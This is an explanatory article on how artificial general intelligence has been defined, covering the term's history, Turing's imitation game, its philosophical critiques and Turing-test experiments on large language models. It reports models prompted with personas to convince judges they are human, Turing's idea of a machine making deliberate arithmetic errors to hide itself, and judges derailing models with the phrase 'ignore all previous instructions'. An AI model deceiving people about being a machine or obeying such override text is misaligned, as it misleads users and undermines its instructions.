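# Defining artificial general intelligence: the Turing test, the rival definitions and the missing threshold

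## Where the term came from and what it was meant to name

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an artificial intelligence (AI) system with abilities as broad as a human's. Engineers build narrow AI, by contrast, for one task or a few, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Researchers have pursued the broad kind since the 1950s, and several of the largest AI companies now aim to build it, but they have no agreed test for when it exists. In September 2026, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to arrive with its new model Astra, while veterans of AGI research looked at largely the same evidence and answered that today's machines did not yet qualify.

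### The original aim of AI

The founders of the field would have found the word "general" unnecessary, because they meant intelligence as a whole, not skill at some particular game or trade. John McCarthy is usually credited with the phrase "artificial intelligence", which he used in a proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The roboticist Rodney Brooks dates the proposal to 31 August 1955 and lists Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon as its other signatories. Their premise was that people could describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* quotes part of this premise.

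Building a thinking machine proved much harder than early AI researchers had hoped. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an outline for a talk, Wang (2007) recounts that several ambitious projects attempted it and all failed, and that mainstream AI turned to domain-specific problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because researchers had recognized how difficult the original problem was. The narrower work succeeded in areas such as chess, medical diagnosis and forecasting, and it came to be called "AI". Some researchers never accepted the change. In a later version of *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang notes that prominent figures used the field's anniversaries to call for a return to the original goal.

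Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who later helped organise AGI research, disliked the new label when he first encountered it. He told an interviewer for Emerj's *Putting the Horse Before the Cart* that AI "should be general by definition", so the extra word seemed redundant. Historically he had a point, since the word was needed only because "AI" had come to cover much besides general intelligence.

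### Two separate coinages

The earliest known use of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland prepared for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud worried about an arms race in which self-replicating factories, or any weapons industry that ran without people, let rival states rearm so fast that each would feel pressed to strike first. He named AI as one of the technologies that could bring this about, and he defined the advanced, general kind.

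Gubrud's definition covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He cared about whether a machine could replace a person in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. It did not have to be conscious or resemble the brain in design.

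He gave the first known definition of AGI, but he also doubted that there would be a moment when machines equalled humans. A machine that reasoned like a person would not tire, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling, so a machine that matched human intelligence would probably exceed human capability. He thought it even more likely that AI systems would develop in "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

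The people who made the term popular had not read him. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who did his doctorate in mathematics because the narrow AI of the 1980s did not interest him, privately called his subject "real AI". He and Cassio Pennachin used "Real AI" as the working title for a collection they were editing of chapters by researchers with similar ambitions. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel says he dropped the title because narrow AI is also real in its own sense, and the name was bound to annoy people. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but took it because nobody suggested anything better. In his blog post *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (Goertzel, 2011), he lists as one of the term's strengths its echo of the "g factor",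 psychologists' name for the general ability that IQ tests are meant to measure.

The dates are uncertain because the participants gave them from memory years later. In his post, Goertzel dates Legg's suggestion to "2002 or so"; in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he says work on the book started around 2001 or 2002. Peter Voss, another contributor, told an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together and that they wrote the book in 2002. His account is broadly compatible with Goertzel's, in which Legg made the suggestion and others agreed, but it spreads the credit more widely. Goertzel also writes in the post that Springer published the book in 2005, whereas the usual date is 2007, and he gives two different years for meeting Gubrud (2009 in the interview, 2010 in the post). These discrepancies don't change the main sequence: Gubrud used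 the term in 1997, it was coined again independently in 2001 or 2002, and the book came out some years later.

### A name for a research programme

Conferences then built a community around the work that the book had named. Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist who had been trying with little success to raise money for Goertzel's projects, held a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008, and the series became annual. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he had wanted an environment where he could attract funds and collaborators. He also found that many AI researchers were already interested in general intelligence but kept quiet about it for fear of their reputations, and the label gave them a way to express that interest openly.

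Goertzel kept the conferences neutral about method, so researchers who favoured logic, learning theory or models of the human mind could all attend. He said that he wanted to separate the goal from the approach. This was a sensible way to build a field, but it gave him little reason to insist on a precise test of success, which would have favoured some approaches over others.

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin use the term to "christen" a body of existing work, which they distinguish from ordinary AI research by its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence in the short term. They add that general intelligence is "not a fully well-defined term" and that researchers do not all mean the same thing by it. In a later volume, Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* describes AGI as research and development in which "intelligence" means a general-purpose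 capability, including the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. On this usage AGI is a field of work, like chemistry, so it makes sense to ask whether a project belongs to it but not whether it "has arrived".

In a 2011 post, Goertzel criticized each word of the term, though he still liked it well enough. He thought "artificial" suggests a mere tool, and "general" promises too much, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. He also argued that "intelligence" has no settled meaning outside abstract mathematics, citing a paper by Legg and Marcus Hutter that collects more than seventy definitions.

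### The neighbouring terms

Several other terms refer to different things, though writers often use them as synonyms for artificial general intelligence and Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* lists some of them as such.

- **Human-level AI** names a height of ability. Nils Nilsson, whom Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) quote in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, wrote in 2005 that such systems should be able to do the tasks for which people get paid.
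- **Strong AI**, in the philosopher John Searle's sense, is the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the phrase for roughly what Goertzel called AGI, but Goertzel avoided it because of Searle's prior use, and because its antonym, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to a program as good at chess as Deep Blue.
- **Transformative AI** is a matter of consequences: Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A set of narrow systems might do that.
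- **Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. Goertzel and his colleagues expected AGI to lead on to it, as Musser reports, since they saw the human level as an arbitrary point.

AGI and superintelligence are now the two terms people confuse most. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Musser separates the two by treating breadth and level of ability as different dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but extremely narrow. The first large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) were barely articulate, but users could ask them almost anything. A system can therefore be broad without being very capable, so people debating "human-level general intelligence" have to specify how much breadth and what level of ability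 they require.

### Definitions, tests and lines

An **operational definition** gives a procedure for deciding whether a term applies. Whether someone is a "competent driver" is a matter of opinion until a licensing office defines the term as anyone who passes its road test. People may still think the test is a poor one, but they can no longer dispute who has passed. Goldfeder and colleagues discuss an example for AI, the coffee test of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which a machine passes if it can make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

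A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. The **harness** is the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts during the test, much as exam rules set whether pupils may use calculators, notes and resits. A speaker at the World Science Festival described the harness as classical programming (loops, conditionals, an interpreter that runs code) and argued that most recent progress had come from such additions and not from larger models. That view is contested, but the harness can have a large effect on scores. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"), a 2026 article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, OpenAI's Astra could score 37 percentage points higher or lower on the same problems depending on the interface. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and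 a harness together, so anyone who defines AGI by a score must also specify the harness.

A **threshold** is a point on a measured scale at which a term begins to apply or a duty begins to bind. Someone has to choose that point. In many countries, for example, people can vote from their eighteenth birthday. Political judgement develops gradually, but legislators needed a cutoff, and age is easy to check.

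Two defects of language make the choice difficult, and they call for different treatment. A term is **ambiguous** if it has several distinct meanings. "Meet me at the bank" may refer to a river or to a building with cashiers, and one more word clears it up. A term is **vague** if it has no sharp boundary. Some people are plainly tall and others plainly not, but competent speakers hesitate over people of middling height. More facts, such as an exact measurement, would not settle these borderline cases, so one can only stipulate a cut-off.

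The term "AGI" is both ambiguous and vague. Agüera y Arcas argues that AGI arrived with language models, because people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things, and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made the same claim in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the whole internet first, but would learn better than people do from far less reading. They agree on many of the facts about how these models learn, but Agüera y Arcas uses the word for range of tasks and Bach uses it for efficiency of learning. They could remove this ambiguity by saying which sense they mean, but choosing a sense would not remove the vagueness. If everyone adopted Bach's, for example, they would still have to decide how little reading is little enough.

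### From programme to finishing line

Researchers could tolerate this imprecision. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, responds to the common objection that nobody can say much about AGI because it is ill-defined. It argues that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars before they had precise definitions of either. This seems right as a defence of research, because a scientist who wants more general systems can tell that one design generalises better than another without knowing where "general" begins.

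Companies later used the term for other purposes. Legg, who had suggested it, went on to found the AI lab DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and others. OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter and defined it in terms of economically valuable work. It then included the term in its agreement with Microsoft. Huxiu reports that under this agreement, Microsoft would have lost its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had reached AGI. According to Huxiu, the term began as a name, became a promise and then a contract clause, and is now a slogan.

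A promise or contract clause that depends on AGI needs a test for whether AGI has been achieved, which the name of a research field does not. Investors who pay for AGI want to know whether they have got it, and a partner whose rights end when it arrives needs a date. The researchers of 2002 provided no such test because they were naming an ambition that most of their colleagues had given up. The best-known candidate is the conversation test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which predates both their term and the phrase "artificial intelligence".

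## Turing's imitation game and what passing it would show

Alan Turing was a British mathematician who broke German codes during the Second World War and then worked on some of the first electronic computers. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that answering it would first require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions came from ordinary usage, the answer would have to come from something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. So he proposed replacing the question with a closely related one that was much less ambiguous. Later in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

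### A party game with a machine in it

Turing's substitute question starts from a game for three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out from typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about the length of his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help, but insisting that she is the woman does little good, because the man can type the same thing.

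Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as in the game between the man and the woman. He says this question replaces "Can machines think?"

Some commentators take the substitution literally and conclude that the machine has to pass for a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland disagrees in his 2004 introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing gives the other part to a man later in the paper, and in 1952 he said that the machine had to pretend to be a man, so he probably meant a contest between a machine and a human of either sex. Copeland adds that the game between the man and the woman is still needed because its error rate is the standard for scoring the machine.

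The players type because Turing wanted a sharp line between physical and intellectual abilities. He saw no more reason to penalise a machine for failing in a beauty contest than to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator may otherwise ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator requests a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The hidden player declines the sonnet, solves the chess problem and, after about thirty seconds, gives the sum as 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. The error fits a tactic Turing describes later, in which a machine programmed for the game makes deliberate arithmetic mistakes so that its accuracy doesn't give it away.

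The interrogator can ask about any subject, so a program that only knows chess would fail when the questions turned to poetry. This is probably why people later treated the test as a marker of general intelligence, a phrase Turing did not use.

### The jury of 1952

Turing changed the rules of the game in a discussion with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, which the BBC broadcast in January 1952. In this version (Turing and Braithwaite, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, 1952), a jury replaces the single interrogator and judges "quite a number of times", sometimes with a real man at the other end. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors, who Turing thought should not be experts on machines. He suggested calling the machines that pass "Grade A" machines, to avoid prejudging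 whether they think.

In *The Turing Test*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2024) points out that each juror in the 1952 version questions a single hidden player. This makes it a two-party test, whereas the 1950 game is a three-party test in which the interrogator talks to a human and a machine and must say which is which. The difference affects scoring because an interrogator with two partners can compare them and knows that exactly one is a machine. A juror with one partner has neither advantage, and may answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being wrong. Turing included real men among the hidden players to discourage this.

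Turing would let the judge ask "anything" and let the machine use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human, according to Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article on the broadcast, *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

### A forecast that became a pass mark

In his 1950 paper, Turing said he believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also expected educated opinion to change enough by the end of the century that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

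Turing predicted that, by a certain date, interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning, and so wrong at least 30% of the time. He was predicting how well machines would do, not setting a pass mark, but his figure became the popular rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges. Supporters of one chatbot invoked this rule in 2014 when it fooled 33%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also distinguishes the prediction, where the percentage and the five minutes are fixed, from the test itself, where they are adjustable.

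There are other reasons to doubt that Turing meant 30% as a criterion. An interrogator who tossed a coin in the three-party game would be right half the time, so one who is right 70% of the time can still tell the players apart fairly well. The only benchmark Turing set for the game itself was how often the interrogator is wrong when the players are a man and a woman. In the 1952 broadcast, according to IEEE Spectrum, he said that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. If 30% in five minutes had been his pass mark, he would have postponed the date by half a century or more within two years. He may have changed his mind, but it is simpler to suppose that he was forecasting two different achievements.

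In a two-party test, the figure is instead the share of conversations in which judges called the machine human. Interpreting it requires knowing how often the same judges called real people human.

### What Turing left open

Turing did not say how long the game should last or how many games a machine must play. Proudfoot notes that Turing did not even say there had to be a time limit, so interrogators might play until they felt sure. Turing said little about the judges, except that he wanted jurors who were not experts on machines. He also gave no instructions for choosing the human player, although it would be easier for a machine to compete with a child or a foreigner than with a fluent adult.

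Proudfoot also finds three scoring rules in the literature. Some writers use the figures from Turing's forecast. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human. A third group follows his question and compares the machine's success with that of the men who pretend to be women.

These rules can give different results for the same conversations. Suppose interrogators mistake a machine for the human in 35 of 100 five-minute games. The machine passes by the forecast's figures but fails by the better-than-chance rule, which requires more than 50. By Turing's comparison, the result depends on how often the men deceived the interrogator. The machine passes if they succeeded in 30 of 100 games and fails if they succeeded in 45.

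The number of games matters too. A weaker machine that would deceive interrogators 20% of the time in the long run has about one chance in three of reaching 30% by luck in ten games, but only about one in a hundred over a hundred games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this point against the objection that an unintelligent machine might pass by accident, because enough long games against varied and skilled opponents can make the probability of an accidental success as small as one likes.

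Turing described a type of test, and whoever runs one has to supply the missing rules. An operational definition would have to set all of those rules in advance, as a licensing office does for its road test.

### Definition, evidence or response

Readers of Turing's paper disagree about what passing the test would prove. Many take Turing to be defining thinking as doing as well in the game as a person. On this reading, a machine that passes thinks and one that fails does not. Ned Block and Robert French, two of the test's best-known critics, read him this way, as does his biographer Andrew Hodges.

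Copeland finds no support in Turing's text for reading the test as a definition of thinking. Turing claimed only to offer a "criterion" for thinking, and in 1952 he said he did not want to define it. If he had to, he said, he could probably say only that it was a sort of buzzing inside his head. He also allowed that a machine might think and yet fail the test, which would be impossible if thinking meant passing it. This evidence seems decisive about what Turing intended. Other people can still adopt his test as a definition, but they have to defend that definition themselves.

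The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 that success in the game is inductive evidence of intelligence. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes him as holding that a machine's success in a rigorous test would give us good enough evidence to infer that it was intelligent. On his view, a pass makes intelligence probable, but later findings can overturn the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his example of a machine that passes and is then found to have been operated by a person by remote control. The strength of the evidence also depends on details Turing left open, since a long series of games against expert questioners supports the inference far better than five minutes with a novice.

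Proudfoot objects that we learn from this only that intelligence is whatever property success in the game indicates. Her own reading relies on a 1948 report Turing wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In it he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and said that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He illustrated this with an early version of the game. A poor chess player, C, plays against either another poor player or a "paper machine", which is a person working through a chess program by hand. C may find it hard to tell which.

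If Proudfoot is right, the interrogator's reaction is part of what makes a machine intelligent. A pass would show that people who can ask the machine anything respond to it as they would to a thinking human, and there would be no hidden fact left to detect. Unlike the definitional reading, this view does not make intelligence depend on the machine's behaviour alone.

Proudfoot takes Turing's 1948 report seriously, as most commentators do not, but her reading has awkward results. Turing wrote there that one person may consider a thing intelligent while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not. A machine could therefore stop counting as intelligent merely because engineers came to understand it. A concept that depends on people's responses also comes close to letting a poll settle whether machines can think, an idea Turing ridiculed in 1950. Proudfoot could answer that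 an interrogator who has tried hard to expose the machine is a much better judge than a poll respondent. Still, the 1950 paper does not repeat the phrase "emotional concept", so she has to assume that Turing had the same idea in mind when he wrote it.

Moor's reading is the most useful for assessing an actual machine because it gives some weight to partial success and does not require a prior theory of thought.

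### What a failure shows

Critics have made two different complaints about the test. One is that a machine could pass without being intelligent, so passing is not *sufficient* for intelligence. The other is that an intelligent machine could fail, so passing is not *necessary*. Copeland illustrates the difference with spontaneous breathing, which is sufficient for being alive but not necessary, since a patient on a ventilator is also alive.

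Turing conceded that passing the test is not necessary for thinking. He observed that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. A machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if somebody does build a machine that plays the game well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. It would fail the test because it would answer truthfully if asked whether it is a machine.

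Failing the test therefore proves little. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti nevertheless write that an AI system that fails it cannot count as intelligent, and the encyclopedia replies that they must have some other test in mind.

Turing did want to defend the claim that passing is sufficient, at least as good evidence of thought. Jefferson had already attacked this claim in a 1949 lecture, saying that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that, taken strictly, this standard would mean that only the machine itself could know that it thinks. The same would hold for other people, whom we credit with thought by a "polite convention". He then imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet. The examiner proposes "a spring day" in place of "a summer's day",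 and the machine objects that the line would not scan. The examiner tries "a winter's day", and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could continue to answer like this. Block and Searle later challenged Turing's claim by imagining machines that could.

### Block's table of answers

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), defends the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two of the signatories of the Dartmouth proposal, had published the core of his argument in 1956, as Copeland notes. It runs as follows:

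1. In a conversation of limited length, the interrogator can type only a finite number of different things.
2. In principle, then, programmers could write a sensible reply to every possible course of the conversation and store all the replies in a table.
3. A machine that did nothing except look up the next reply would pass the test.
4. Such a machine would not be intelligent. Block credits it with "all of the intelligence of a toaster".
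5. So passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence.

The size of the table weakens the argument as it applies to real machines. The table needs an entry for each history of the conversation, because a good reply depends on what came before. If the interrogator had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each turn, there would be 1,000 histories after one turn, a million after two, and 10⁸¹ after twenty-seven, which is more than the usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Real interrogators can choose from far more than 1,000 remarks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Drew McDermott calculated in 2014 that a table for fifty exchanges would have about 10²²²⁷⁸ nodes, an average growth of roughly 10⁴⁴⁶ times per exchange.

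Copeland concludes that the machine Block describes belongs to some other possible world. A definition of thinking would have to hold in every possible world, as the definition of a bachelor as unmarried does, but Turing needed his principle to hold only in ours. In the 1952 discussion, Newman remarked that a machine could find the best move in chess by analysing every variation, but that this would take thousands of millions of years. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty.

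Other replies accept the table but dispute what follows from it. One can deny the fourth premise by arguing that the machine does process information and so has some intelligence, however inefficient. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) agrees that the machine has no intelligence, but attributes this to its use of language rather than its internal processes. Ben-Yami compares the machine to a suitor who recites lines that someone else whispers to him.

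Copeland's reply successfully defends what Turing claimed, but it does not establish that every machine that passes is intelligent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, ruling out the giant lookup table does not rule out every other way of faking intelligence. Block's argument defeats the reading of the test as a definition, but it does little harm to Moor's reading, which treats a pass as evidence. Someone who holds that view can look inside the machine and withdraw the verdict if there is a table in it.

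### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass characters back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's.

Searle's first premise is that he would understand no Chinese, however good the answers were. The second is that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, since it too only manipulates symbols according to their shapes. It follows that running a program, even one that passes the Turing test in Chinese, is not enough for understanding.

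Most critics attack the step from the man to the computer. They say the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and paper, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not, just as a person understands things that no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of this argument, known as the systems reply, say that his head would then contain a second system, which understands Chinese but whose understanding he cannot report. Here each side relies on an intuition that the other does not share.

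Practical limits do not answer Searle's argument as they did Block's. The physicist Frank Tipler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, estimated that a person running such a program by hand at conversational speed would need the output of 300 million large nuclear power plants. Nobody could do that, but a computer might run the program quickly, and Searle argues that speed adds no understanding.

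Searle's Chinese room gives a serious reason to doubt that conversation is enough to show meaning or consciousness. The argument hardly applies to a test of ability, because by hypothesis the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker does. Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI, for example, was based on whether a machine could do the work, and it explicitly did not require the machine to be conscious.

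### French's cultural questions

French argued in 1990 that the test was too hard because it required humanlike intelligence. He imagined an island where the only flying creatures were seagulls, and where philosophers decided that a thing can fly if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. An aeroplane would fail this test. In his view the Turing test has the same flaw, because it provides "a guarantee not of intelligence, but of culturally-oriented intelligence".

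French argues that many human judgements draw on unconscious associations, which people acquire by living with a human body in a particular culture. An interrogator can reveal these associations with odd questions, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, having first asked a sample of people the same questions to learn how humans typically answer. He also assumes that only something that had experienced the world as people do would answer as they do. A machine without that experience would therefore fail the test, however intelligent it was.

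This argument repeats what Turing had conceded if it means only that passing the test isn't necessary for intelligence. It also doesn't show that passing is insufficient, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anything with culturally oriented intelligence has intelligence. French's real complaint was that the test sets a sufficient condition that no machine will ever meet, which makes it useless as a goal. Even so, in *The Turing Test* (2000), his review of the test's first fifty years, he predicted that it would remain important.

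Proudfoot maintains that Turing's game excludes the trick questions that computer scientists use to unmask chatbots. Turing's preference for jurors without expertise gives her some support, but her claim is hard to reconcile with his remark on the radio that the judge may ask anything. The better reply to French disputes his premise that a machine would need to have lived a human life to pass. Large language models learn from enormous quantities of text by people who have lived such lives, and the text contains many of their associations about names, foods and feelings. Experiments would have to show whether it contains enough of them. If it does, a machine could pass without that experience, and we could infer less from a pass than French supposed about how the machine came by its answers.

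## How the Turing test was passed and why no single moment was recognised

French's argument required experiments, but for decades people tested conversation programs mainly in demonstrations and contests, whose organisers chose the rules Turing had not specified. Several programs "passed" under one set of rules or another. Large controlled experiments began only in the 2020s.

### Programs and contests before language models

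Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT published the first famous conversation program, ELIZA, in 1966. In its best-known script, it played a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and fitted the user's own words into a prepared reply. If a user mentioned their mother, for example, it might ask to hear more about their family. The role was easy to imitate because a therapist can keep a conversation going with questions, without showing any knowledge. Many users still credited the program with understanding and empathy (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, *Judging the Judges*, 2025). Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, and it is the usual reason for distrusting the verdicts of untrained judges.

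In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby tested PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teleprinter, and other psychiatrists who read the transcripts picked out the program about as well as they would have by guessing. PARRY had passed a kind of Turing test, but the judges only had to tell it from people whose own answers might be suspicious, evasive or beside the point.

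The businessman Hugh Loebner founded an annual contest in 1990, with a grand prize for a program that judges could not tell from a person and a smaller prize for each year's best entrant. The organisers awarded the smaller prize every year but never the grand one, and the contest ended around 2020. Critics complained that it rewarded simple tricks and relied on untrained judges who had to decide quickly. At the first contest, in 1991, some judges thought a woman answering questions about Shakespeare was a computer, one of them because supposedly no human would know so much about him.

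In 1995 Marvin Minsky, a signatory of the Dartmouth proposal, called Loebner's contest an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to anyone who got Loebner to stop it. Loebner pointed out that the contest would stop when a program won the grand prize, so Minsky had in effect offered the winner another $100. He then announced Minsky as a co-sponsor.

At a festival in Guwahati, India, in 2011, volunteers held four-minute typed chats with either a person or Cleverbot, a program that reuses things people have typed to it in earlier conversations. The volunteers and the audience voted on whether each chat partner seemed human. Cleverbot was voted human 59.3% of the time, and the real people 63.3%. However, the audience could not ask follow-up questions, and the low score for the real people suggests that the voters were not very good at telling people from programs.

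The most publicised announcement came in June 2014, at an event the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges held five-minute typed conversations with a hidden machine and a hidden person side by side. A program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odessa, convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. The organisers declared that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

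Other researchers rejected the claim almost at once. The organisers had used the 30% rule, which is based on misreading Turing's forecast as a pass mark. Critics also objected that the character, a boy writing in a foreign language, led the judges to excuse gaps in knowledge, odd grammar and changes of subject. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version how many legs a camel has, it answered somewhere between two and four.

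### Jones and Bergen's two-party tests

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego when they began, have run the most thorough series of Turing tests on large language models. They started with a public website where visitors chatted for up to five minutes with a hidden partner and then said whether it was a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) analysed 4,730 of these games. Visitors judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 6% to 49.7% of games, depending on the prompt, the written instructions for how the model should behave. They judged real people to be human in 66%.

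The best prompt told the model to be young, "kind of sassy", brief, bad at maths and careless about spelling. Instructions to make more spelling mistakes generally raised the score. ELIZA, which Jones and Bergen included as a baseline, scored 22%, slightly better than every version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

The website had drawbacks, since anyone could take part and some people played many times. For the next experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 participants through Prolific, a paid research platform, and gave each a single game. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%.

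Whether GPT-4 passed depends on the scoring rule. Jones and Bergen set the threshold at 50%, reasoning that judges who do no better than chance cannot detect the machine, and GPT-4 passed by that rule. But judges called the real people human significantly more often than they did GPT-4, so it failed if a machine must be as convincing as a person. Cleverbot came within four percentage points of the human score in 2011, whereas GPT-4 fell thirteen short. Scores depend on the judges and rules of each test, so these results do not show that Cleverbot was better at conversation.

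Real people may score so low because judges now expect a lot of machines. Jones and Bergen point out that when chatbots were poor, any fluent partner was obviously a person. A judge who thinks a machine could have written almost anything will suspect real people too.

### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen next moved to Turing's three-party format of 1950, which let judges compare the machine directly with a person. They released the results as a preprint in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the full paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in May 2026. Jones and Bergen tested 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 Prolific participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human trying to be recognised as human. The judge had five minutes and saw the two conversations on a split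 screen. A typical game contained only about eight messages.

The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each ran with two prompts. The short prompt instructed the model to convince the judge in a Turing test that it was human, and included some background on the game and recent news. The persona prompt added the character of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of games in which judges chose the machine as the human.

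| Machine | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. The students were harder to fool than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus slang and where to have lunch, but most of them still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

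Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new online participants and fifteen-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before but still could not pick out the two language models.

### What the judges looked for

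Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing's sample questions were about poetry, chess and arithmetic. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the flow of the conversation or the style of the writing, such as a typing error or a casual phrase, and many said they could just tell.

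These were poor guides. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or used a known trick for derailing language models, such as telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried this. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, which counters part of French's argument. Jones and Bergen suggest the reason is that people have written so much about love or the feel of the wind that a model can easily imitate it.

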